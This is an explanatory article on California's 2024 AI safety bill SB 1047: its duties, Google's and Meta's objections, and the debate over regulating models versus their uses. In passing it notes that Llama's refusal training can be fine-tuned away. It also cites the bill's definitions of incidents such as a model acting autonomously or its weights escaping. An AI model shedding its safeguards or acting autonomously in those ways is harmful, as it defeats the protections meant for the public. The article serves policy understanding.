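# Google's and Meta's objections to California's SB 1047

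## What was SB 1047, and what would it have required of Google and Meta?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies developing the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, guard against those dangers and report to the state on how they did so. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

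The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as did Google and Meta, which were both building models close to the size it covered.

A model is the trained core of a system such as a chatbot. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts and which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Google keeps the weights of its main Gemini models on its own servers, where customers can use the models. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and users had downloaded them more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024). A model that anyone can download, run and alter is an open-weight model, though Meta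 and most people in the debate said "open source".

### The drafts and the votes

The bill went through twelve versions between February and September. The dates and votes below come from *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a page on the legislation-tracking site BillSponsor.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
| 20 March; 8, 16 and 30 April; 16 May | Five amended drafts in the Senate | Committees: 9–0, 11–0, 5–0 |
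| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
| 5 June | First amended draft in the Assembly | |
| 20 June | Second amended draft in the Assembly | Privacy committee, 18 June: 8–0 |
| 3 July | Third amended draft in the Assembly | Judiciary committee, 2 July: 9–1 |
| 19 and 22 August | Last two amended drafts | Appropriations committee, 15 August: 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
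| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 3 September | Enrolled (final) text | |
| 9 September | Bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Governor vetoes the bill | |

When Google and Meta wrote to lawmakers in late June, the current draft of the bill was the 20 June version, which was replaced on 3 July. It followed a hearing on 18 June, for which the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had prepared an analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with a substantial rewrite of the bill attached. Among other things, the rewrite removed the "limited duty exemption", which had freed a developer from most duties if it could show, before training, that its model would lack hazardous capabilities. The firms were therefore objecting to a text that was only days old and that differs in several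 places from the enrolled version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed.

### Which models the bill covered

Nearly all the bill's duties concerned "covered models". Until 2027, a new model would have been covered if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it and that amount of computing cost more than $100 million.

An operation is a single step of arithmetic on a chip, such as an addition or multiplication. Operations on whole numbers ("integer" operations) and on numbers with a fractional part ("floating-point" operations) both counted toward the bill's threshold of 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. Training a model takes an enormous number of operations, and the total grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. The count measures the work that went into training, but it does not directly measure what the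 finished model can do or how fast the machines ran.

For the cost test, a developer would have had to reasonably estimate the cost of training from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Google and Meta train models on their own hardware, but they would have estimated the cost as if they had rented it. The bill originally had no cost test. The March draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

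No model in June 2024 reached the bill's computing threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the required computing, and noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at that lower level, 10^25. So the bill would have applied to later, larger models, not to the versions of Gemini and Llama then in use.

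From 1 January 2027, a state body could have raised or lowered the operation count by regulation to keep pace with the technology. The June draft gave this power to the Frontier Model Division, a new office inside the state's Government Operations Agency, while the enrolled text gave it to the agency itself. The $100 million figure would have risen with inflation, and only the legislature could have changed it otherwise.

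### Fine-tuning and derivatives

Developers and users often take a finished model and train it a little further on new data, which changes its behaviour at a small part of the original cost. This is fine-tuning, and the bill had to settle who was responsible for the result. It drew the line at 3 × 10^25 operations, a little under a third of the threshold for a new model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties itself. (The enrolled text also required that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.)

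Below the line, the altered copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept certain duties for it. The same term took in three other things:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed by means other than fine-tuning, for instance by removing its safeguards or connecting it to new tools
- a copy combined with other software

If Meta had released the weights of a covered Llama model and a small firm had fine-tuned them for legal work on a few rented chips, the firm would not have been a developer under the bill. Its version would have been a derivative of Meta's model. The same rule would have applied to Google for any covered model whose weights it published, but outsiders have far fewer copies of a model that stays on a company's own servers.

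SB 1047's duties to assess risk in advance and put safeguards in place applied to derivatives of a model whether or not the developer controlled them, but its duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reports applied only to derivatives the developer controlled.

### Critical harm

The danger that all this testing was meant to find had its own definition. In the draft of 20 June, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces along with the other versions, a "critical harm" was any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused or enabled it:

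- someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would cripple security, the economy, public health or safety in the state
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it with the requisite intent
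- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Harm from information a model gave out did not count if the information was publicly accessible anyway. Ordinary AI harms, such as biased decisions, defamation or deepfakes, fell outside the definition unless they reached this scale. Later drafts adjusted the wording, most visibly by replacing "enabled" with "materially enabled".

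### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure its systems against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled, well-funded adversaries who attack over a long period and by several routes. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run, the covered model and every derivative under the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could build this ability into the hardware that trains or runs the model. The committee also explained that copies outside the developer's control were exempt, so Meta would not have needed a way to switch off a Llama model on somebody else's computer.

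The central document the bill would have required was a written "safety and security protocol". In the June draft, it had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model, or derivative, posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though this did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The August drafts replaced this standard with reasonable care, a term from negligence law. The protocol had to specify which tests and results would provide the assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to explain how the testing accounted for changes people might make to the model after training, and for the possibility of someone using it to build another dangerous model. It also had to set out the conditions for a full shutdown, and state its requirements clearly enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them.

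The bill would have required senior staff to ensure that the company followed the protocol as written, and the company to review it every year. The June draft required the company to send a copy to the Frontier Model Division and to send any changes within ten business days. The enrolled text instead required it to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general, who could request the full version.

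Before using the model or making it available to anyone else, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and then put reasonable safeguards in place against such harm. Before release, the developer would also have had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives to the specific model or derivative responsible.

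The bill also prohibited a developer from using a model commercially or publicly, or releasing it, if an unreasonable risk remained that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm. The developer judged that risk itself, without needing a licence or an official's approval first, and was accountable for its judgement afterwards.

**After release.** The continuing duties were mostly ones of checking and reporting.

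SB 1047 would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it. This meant an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of four ways: a model acting on its own without a user's request; the theft, escape, accidental release or similar loss of a model's weights; a critical failure of the controls around a model; or unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm. Developers would have reported to the Frontier Model Division under the June draft and to the attorney general under the enrolled text.

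Each year, the company's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a document on its compliance, for as long as the model or a derivative under the company's control remained available. The document had to describe the critical harms that the model might cause, the outcome of the risk assessment, and the chance that the protocol would prove insufficient. The first was due within 30 days of the model's release. The June version of the bill required a certification under penalty of perjury, so knowingly lying in it could have been a crime. By September, the bill instead required a statement of compliance without that penalty.

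Outside audits would have been the last requirement to take effect. The June draft required a certificate from an accredited third-party auditor before release, starting in 2028. The enrolled text required annual independent audits starting in 2026 and publication of the auditors' reports in redacted form.

### Computing clusters, employees and a public cloud

SB 1047 would have imposed some duties on companies that rent out computing power, whether or not they developed models. The bill defined a "computing cluster" as a set of machines, linked by a very fast data-centre network, that could train AI and perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum capacity, running at full speed, would take between eleven and twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

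When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and why it wanted the machines. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, log the IP addresses the customer connected from, keep its records for seven years in case the state asked for them, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. Google would have had these duties through its cloud business, in addition to its duties as a developer; Meta had no comparable business. The June draft would also have required cluster operators, and developers that sold access to covered models, to publish uniform price schedules, but the enrolled text omitted this requirement.

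SB 1047 would have barred developers from preventing employees from telling the attorney general that the company was breaking the act's safety rules, and from retaliating against those who did. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. LAist noted that existing California law mainly protected people who reported violations of law. The final bill would also have protected workers who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be a covered model.

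A separate part of the bill would have started work on CalCompute, a public cluster to give researchers, startups and community groups computing power that few of them could afford. This part placed no duty on Google or Meta and depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### Enforcement

The bill let California's attorney general sue over a breach of its safety duties. It gave private citizens no such right but left their rights under other laws unchanged. Under the June draft, a court could award damages to people harmed by a violation and impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The court could also order a developer to change its conduct or delete the model and its weights, but only in response to death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety.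 If affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and that structure would have blocked recovery, the court was to disregard it and hold the affiliates jointly liable.

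## What did Google and Meta each say, and where did they differ?

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, set out the company's objections in a five-page letter to Scott Wiener in late June 2024. Google also wrote to lawmakers, but reporters quoted much less of its letter, so the public record has less detail about Google's position.

### Meta's letter

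According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of safe and responsible development of the most capable models but had "significant concerns" about how the bill pursued it.

Testing was one of them. The developer's written protocol had to name its tests, and Sherman called this "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". No benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill had in mind, he wrote, and industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, so that different people can run it on different models and compare the results.)

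Ari Kagan, speaking for the bill's sponsor, Economic Security California Action, told an Assembly committee on 18 June that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised action similar to the bill's testing requirements in Seoul a month earlier (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024, hearing transcript). Those promises were voluntary, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general could have sued a company that skipped its testing. Sherman complained that the state would be enforcing a duty nobody yet knew how to meet.

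Sherman also wrote that the bill put "disproportionate obligations on model developers" because they could be held responsible for how others used their technology. *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, Government Technology's reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story, reports this objection. Sherman thought the obligations were unrealistic for companies that publish their models' weights.

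In the economic part of the letter, Sherman therefore expected the bill to deter AI innovation in California and discourage the release of open models like Llama, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a version of the CalMatters story that LAist also ran. He argued that small businesses and startups would lose out. Few of them can afford to train a large model, so many build on weights that a bigger company has released for free. If the bigger company stops releasing weights, these startups are worse off, even though the bill places no duty on them.

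Sherman made most of these objections in one sentence, which Benzinga's *Meta, Google Slam California's AI Safety Bill* reproduced in a summary of an Associated Press report. He told lawmakers the bill would make the AI ecosystem less safe, jeopardise open-source models that startups and small businesses relied on, depend on standards that did not exist, and introduce "regulatory fragmentation". Fragmentation means that rules differ from place to place, so a company that releases one model everywhere would have to satisfy all of them.

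"Less safe" is the boldest of the four charges, and the sentence gives no reason for it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, gave one when he testified against the bill on 2 July. He predicted that Americans would stop publishing open models and that within a year everyone would be using ones from overseas, probably from China (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). Stoica was not speaking for Meta, though, and Sherman may have had a different reason in mind.

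### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered the same day. He thanked his critics for their feedback and said he would keep talking to them, but he denied that the bill would hurt small companies: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." He added that some in the tech sector opposed any AI regulation, no matter how narrow.

Neither half of that quotation fully answers Sherman's point. A startup exempt from every duty in the bill could still suffer if Meta stopped publishing its largest models, and Sherman had written about discouragement, not a ban. The two men disagreed about how Meta would behave under the law. Meta was better placed than anyone to predict that, but it also had a reason to make its prediction sound dire.

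Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, said it would push companies out of California. Government Technology reported that Wiener called this a straw man because the bill covered any company doing business in the state, not just those with offices there. He said companies had made similar threats over California's data privacy law and had not followed through.

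This is a strong answer to a threat to relocate. Even if Meta had moved every engineer to Texas, it would have owed the same duties unless it stopped doing business in California. But that answer doesn't address the response that Sherman's letter mostly described, in which a company stays in the state and releases less.

At the hearing on 2 July, Wiener said that Meta, the biggest open-source model developer he knew of, had publicly committed to the testing that opponents were calling impossible. He said he was "all ears" if someone thought the bill described the testing wrongly.

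### Meta in August

Meta did not publicly take up that invitation. In early August, Kevin McKinley, the company's state policy manager, met the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper's *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that he said Meta was "aligned with the way (Wiener) describes the bill" and with Wiener's goals, but remained concerned about the effect on innovation, particularly in California and in open source.

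The wording is careful. McKinley agreed with the bill as Wiener described it, which leaves open the possibility that the text did something else.

He also said that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Companies normally red-line a bill, or mark proposed changes on its text, to ask for a version they can accept. Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, had done something similar on 23 July, when it sent Assemblymember Buffy Wicks a list of changes and signalled that it could support the bill if lawmakers adopted them. One proposed change was to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes, rather than enforce the rules before any harm had occurred.

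McKinley's remark suggests that Meta objected to the bill's basic design and that no amendments would have won its support. This is an inference from one sentence, and a company may call a bill unfixable for tactical reasons. When Wiener announced large amendments the following week, Meta declined to discuss them.

### Google's letter

Google's best-documented objection was that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". In mid-August, The Markup quoted the phrase from Google's letter to lawmakers but did not give the letter's date or signatory.

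Deployment means using a model in a product or service, so Google was saying that California would become a bad place to sell AI as well as to build it. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) noted in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that the only significant mandatory rules on general AI in the West were in the European Union's AI Act, and that those had yet to take effect. Google's claim is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, because even a mild law would have put California near the bottom of a ranking by regulatory burden. Such a ranking would also be little help to a company deciding where to put its laboratories, since moving them out of California would not have exempted a company that still did business there. Google might have replied that legal risk, talent and political mood together determine how favourable a jurisdiction is, but the quoted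 phrase doesn't include its reasoning.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research organisation that studies international affairs, Google also argued that the state should regulate uses of AI and leave development alone. Carnegie wrote that Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations all predicted that regulating development would hamper innovation and make California and the United States less competitive. This is good evidence that the bill's opponents in general made the argument, but weaker evidence of what Google in particular wrote, since Carnegie was summarising the views of a dozen or more organisations in one sentence.

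Benzinga's headline attributed the claim about a "less safe" ecosystem to both companies, but the article quoted only Sherman making it.

Google clearly opposed SB 1047. Lovely wrote that Google and Meta had taken an "unusually strong" position against the bill, while other developers let trade associations speak for them or asked for a weaker version. Microsoft told him that it was officially neutral and preferred a national law. In September the public broadcaster KQED named Google and Meta among the companies that had lobbied against both SB 1047 and a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on discriminatory uses of AI. Regulating uses of AI, then, was not always enough to win the two companies' support.

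### Whistleblowers

The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their lengthy letters to lawmakers. When its reporter asked about the provisions, Google declined to comment and Meta declined to make McKinley available.

Wiener told the privacy committee on 18 June that protections for whistleblowers had been in the bill since the beginning, so the companies had not overlooked a late addition. The subject was also in the news that month, partly because more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had called in early June for stronger protection for people who warn about dangerous AI. They said many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill quoted from their open letter, and the committee recommended expanding the protections.

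The companies may have had no objection to these provisions, or they may have preferred not to argue in public against something their own employees wanted, and their statements don't show which.

### Trade groups, executives and employees

Trade associations did most of the public arguing against SB 1047, and they started well before either company. Groups representing the largest technology firms opposed the bill from the time it was unveiled in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. On 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) led a coalition letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The signatories wrote that they shared the goal of safe AI, but thought the federal government was already dealing with the issue and California would add to an increasingly fragmented set of rules. Three months later,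 Sherman also began by supporting the goal of safe AI and made the same complaint about fragmentation.

At the hearings of 18 June and 2 July, speakers for CalChamber, TechNet and several other associations opposed the bill. Nobody spoke as a representative of Google or Meta.

Membership in a trade association is, on its own, weak evidence of what a company thought of SB 1047. Lovely noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet. TechNet opposed the bill outright, while Anthropic was offering to support an amended version.

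The arguments also differed in content. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which a group of trade associations sent after the bill had passed, dismissed the harms the bill targeted as "entirely theoretical". Sherman, by contrast, endorsed the aim of developing powerful models safely, and his complaint about missing benchmarks would make little sense if there were nothing worth measuring.

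A similar caution applies to the alert that the CalChamber coalition sent to Assembly members on 23 August, published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). The coalition mainly objected that the bill held developers liable for harm that others caused, and so would rule out open-sourcing large models. It also objected to the checks that cloud providers would have had to make on their customers. Google had a direct interest in those checks and Meta had almost none, but the objection is the coalition's, and reading it into Google's letter would be guesswork.

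Meta was closer to another group, the AI Alliance, which it launched with IBM to promote open development of AI. The Alliance had more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the physics laboratory CERN, so it did not represent Meta alone. Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on a town hall meeting with the senator, listed the Alliance among the bill's opponents, and the Alliance later backed a veto.

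The most outspoken person at Meta was Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, who posted about the bill on his own account. In June he asked whether SB 1047 would end the Californian technology industry. He argued that startups and university researchers who work on large models could not do without open-source AI, and said, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." Around the time of the July hearing, he attacked an "apocalyptic cult guru" on X, referring to a video clip of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored the bill.

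Sherman and McKinley used none of that invective when they spoke for Meta. But LeCun's remark about Meta being fine fits Sherman's argument better than it first seems to. Meta could have operated under the bill by keeping its largest models to itself, as its competitors did, and everyone who had been using them for free would then have been worse off.

Some employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and signed a letter supporting SB 1047, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Among prominent former Google employees, AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, formerly chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

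### The two companies compared

The table includes only what the companies said themselves, except in the row that draws on the Carnegie Endowment. Where Google's column is blank, the press quoted nothing from Google on the subject, though Google may well have raised some of these points too.

| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on California | The bill would deter innovation and push companies out | The state would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop and deploy AI |
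| Regulating development instead of harmful uses | Opposed, according to the Carnegie Endowment | Opposed, according to the Carnegie Endowment |
| Safety tests | The necessary benchmarks did not exist | – |
| Harm done by others with a model | Obligations on developers were disproportionate, and on open-source providers unrealistic | – |
| Startups and small businesses | They would lose a way to compete | – |
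| Rules in other places | The bill would add to fragmentation | – |
| Whistleblower protection | Little said | Little said |
| Main emphasis | Open-source models | California's competitive position |
| Remedy | No public list of amendments; McKinley called the bill hard to fix | – |

Meta only implied which remedies it preferred. Sherman wrote that industry and governments were already working on benchmarks, which implies that the state should wait for them to finish. His worry about fragmentation implies that he preferred one set of rules to many. Neither point was a proposal that legislators could have written into the bill. OpenAI, by contrast, explicitly supported federal regulation in its separate letter of 21 August.

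The companies' different emphases match their different businesses. On 23 July, about four weeks after Sherman's letter, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, the largest version of which has 405 billion parameters. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. That is 38 percent of the bill's threshold of 10^26. The bill could easily have covered Meta's next model, since a successor trained with 2.7 times as much computing would have exceeded the threshold. It would probably have met the bill's cost test as well, because 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million at the time.

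The duties on derivatives would have been the main difficulty for an open-weight model like Llama. Meta trains Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune that refusal away, and Meta probably cannot prevent it. The bill would still have required Meta to give reasonable assurance about altered copies as well as its own. Understanding AI concluded that the only way to comply might be to withhold the weights.

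Meta also expected to profit from openness. In an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had saved billions of dollars by releasing its server and data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them, and had gained from what outsiders built with its open software. He also expected open models to benefit the world by keeping power out of the hands of a few companies. So when Sherman wrote about startups, he was also defending a commercial strategy. That was probably why he wrote what he did, though this is an inference.

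Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told the Chronicle more bluntly that Meta was trying to avoid spending more time and money on testing. This explains less, because Meta had already promised to test its models, and reporters quoted nothing from its letter about the expense. Still, the company may have been happy to promise tests on its own terms but unwilling to answer to the attorney general for them.

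Google's interests were more mixed. The duties on derivatives would have troubled it much less than Meta, because it kept its strongest models closed. The models whose weights it published, the Gemma family, were far too small for the bill to cover. Google also had a history of openness, including its 2018 release of BERT, a language model that laid the groundwork for the models behind ChatGPT. Its cloud business would have brought it duties that Meta did not face. A general complaint about California as a place to develop and deploy AI fits a company with such varied business, but we can't tell from a single quoted phrase which of these duties bothered Google most.

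Some critics suspected that large technology companies had drafted SB 1047 themselves. Wiener denied this at a town hall meeting reported by Transformer, saying that the companies had "not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly". The suspicion had some basis. Understanding AI thought that the bill might split the market into powerful closed models and much weaker open ones, in which case Google would have been selling the stronger kind while Meta's free alternative fell behind. If Google had mainly wanted to handicap open rivals, it had a reason to support the bill or at least stay quiet, so its opposition counts against that motive.

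## Should the law govern the making of a model or its uses?

Google and Meta both wanted California to regulate the uses of AI rather than the development of models, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued much the same publicly while the bill was before the Assembly. *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024) addressed legislators "from Connecticut to California" on 26 June. One of the principles was to focus on outputs rather than processes, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulation*. In a talk at the Australian National University eight weeks later, Walker suggested regulating AI by application, according to an audience member's blog post, Higher Education Whisperer's *Google on Designing Tech Policy for AI* (2024).

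*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) lists Meta's Yann LeCun among the critics who objected to the bill's focus on models instead of their uses. The press quoted little of either company's reasoning on this point, so most of the argument below comes from trade associations and individual critics.

### The case for regulating uses

The same large model can answer a question about a refund, summarise a patient's records or write computer code. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and opposed the bill, wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that AI is like an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot tell which.

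If that is right, the risk depends on who deploys the model and for what. Ng gave healthcare as an example of a risky application. Unlike the model's developer, a hospital knows which decisions it hands to the software and how an error would affect a patient. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained in its letter of 26 March, which CCIA (2024) published, that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications".

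Other states had already passed laws of the kind these critics preferred. The Carnegie commentary *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) described a Utah law requiring generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic, and a Colorado law against discrimination by high-risk systems. The Colorado law binds developers as well as deployers, so regulating uses can also impose duties on developers. NetChoice and its co-signatories (2024) told Newsom that legislation holding bad actors directly responsible could deal with any potential misuse.

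Finally, the coalition argued in its March letter that the bill equated a model's size with its risk, and so imposed heavy costs on responsible developers of large models while ignoring small models that could do more damage.

In Australia, Walker gave the example of the old rule that someone had to walk with a red flag in front of a motor car. The blogger answered that roads at the time were not designed for cars and that no safety standards existed. Another difficulty with the example is that the rule regulated the use of cars, and did so badly. Modern car law covers both manufacture and use, with crash standards for manufacturers and licences for drivers.

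### The case for testing before release

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that the worst uses were already crimes. A startup founder pointed out in an opinion piece for the Los Angeles Times (2024) that cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons are illegal, but that existing law lacked a way to prevent the harm. A regulator can impose duties in advance on a hospital that uses high-risk AI, because the hospital has an address, a licence and something to lose. Someone planning to poison a city's water has no reason to register with the regulator.

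Only the developer can examine the model before everyone else has it. Government Technology quoted Wiener as saying, "Let's do the safety evaluation up front." He thought developers would probably face legal liability for a catastrophe anyway, but he wanted testing to prevent one.

Timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can change the model or cut off the customer, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher who supported the bill, argued that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm. Kohler reported him as saying that forbidding illegal activity in the terms of service was no remedy.

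House Science Committee Democrats who opposed the bill responded by arguing for federal control of the physical tools that people need to make weapons. They also noted that a state law could not stop someone elsewhere from releasing an open model. A would-be poisoner needs materials and equipment as well as instructions, so controls on materials and equipment would work whichever model the person had used. Such controls would do much less against a cyberattack, which needs little beyond a computer.

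Much of the argument over where to regulate was a disagreement about how likely and how large the danger was. When the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September, it described the threats as in no way imminent. If that is true, punishing wrongdoers afterwards looks adequate, because there will be few of them and the damage will be limited. But if a single misuse could kill thousands of people, punishment comes too late to be the main safeguard.

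A letter that Mozilla (2024) published in August proposed dividing responsibility according to how far developers and deployers can each cause or reduce a harm. Both sides could use this principle. It would give the employer much of the responsibility for a biased hiring tool, but the developer would be responsible if a model helped someone make a nerve agent, since there may be no deployer.

California could regulate both the making of models and their uses. Wiener told Goldman that other bills in the same session dealt with algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and AI revenge porn, and said, "You can't do everything in one bill". Google and Meta had also lobbied against at least one of those bills.

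### Three cases under both approaches

Suppose an airline uses a very large model to answer customers, a laboratory's small model, trained on biological data, turns out to be good at designing toxins, and an anonymous attacker uses a very large model to break into a power grid's control systems.

| | A law on models, like SB 1047 | A law on uses |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's assistant | Makes the developer test for catastrophic dangers. Misses wrong answers about refunds and unfair treatment of customers | Can make the airline disclose the AI and prevent discrimination. Leaves the underlying model untested |
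| Small biology model | Misses it, because the model is far below the threshold | Catches a company that uses it in regulated work. Misses a stranger who downloads it |
| Attack on the grid | Makes the developer look for the ability and add safeguards before release. Misses it if the tests fail or the attacker picks an uncovered model | Punishes the attacker, if the police can find one. Puts no duty on anyone beforehand |

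The airline and the attacker may be using the same model. The airline looks like the coalition's best example because it seems absurd to test a refund assistant for its knowledge of nerve gas, but the developer would test the model once, before release, and not again for every customer with a harmless purpose. Ng's comparison with a motor is a poor guide here, because a manufacturer sells each motor to one buyer, whereas a single model can serve both the airline and the attacker at the same time.

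The coalition was right that SB 1047 left a gap by not covering small biology models. Small scientific models are common. The letter Mozilla published cited MegaMolBART, an Nvidia model trained on a text notation for molecules. That model may be harmless, but SB 1047 would not have required anyone to check. The bill's supporters could fairly answer that a law need not cover every danger to be worth passing, but they would still be conceding the gap.

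In the grid case, the result depends on how the developer releases the model. If the attacker reaches Gemini through Google's servers, Google is both developer and operator, so a law on uses could require it to watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. If the attacker has downloaded a Llama model, Meta has no part in running it, and the law could have required something of Meta only before release. Regulating uses instead of models would therefore have relieved Meta of more obligations than it would have relieved Google of.

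### Is computing power a good way to choose which models to regulate?

The complaint about size partly misdescribes the threshold. The bill would have required developers to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and take precautions, but it would not have classified those models as dangerous. A developer could still have released a model that passed.

A count of operations also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the bill's security duties started, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which staff prepared for the June hearing, accepted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm and that models at 10^26 might turn out to be completely harmless. It gave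 this as the reason for letting a state office revise the threshold from 2027.

The coalition wanted a better measure than computing power, but when the March draft offered an alternative test based on performance, it complained that it could not tell which models the test would cover. By September, the California Chamber of Commerce was complaining that the bill focused on computing power and cost "rather than capability". Both complaints can be sincere, since one may want a capability test and still dislike a vague one. But Sherman had told Wiener in June that no benchmarks existed for this kind of testing, and without them a threshold based on dangerous capabilities would have been harder to apply than a count of operations.

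The threshold for fine-tuning was harder to defend. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. Under SB 1047, the original developer kept its duties until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning, though a change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous.

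NetChoice and its co-signatories argued that the cost test's "average market price" would be hard to establish because large customers negotiate private prices for cloud computing. That matters only for a model whose cost is close to $100 million. Falling prices were a more serious problem. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* raised the possibility that a later rival could escape the bill because the same computing had become cheaper. The Assembly committee also recognized this problem and noted that the legislature might have to update the $100 million figure.

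Events since then have weakened the link between training compute and capability. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with about 37 billion parameters used for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta had used more than eleven times as many for the largest Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, yet V3 equalled or beat that model on most standard tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained V3 further to produce R1, which reasons at length before it answers and came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Such models owe some of their strength to the computing they use while answering, but SB 1047 counted only the computing used in training.

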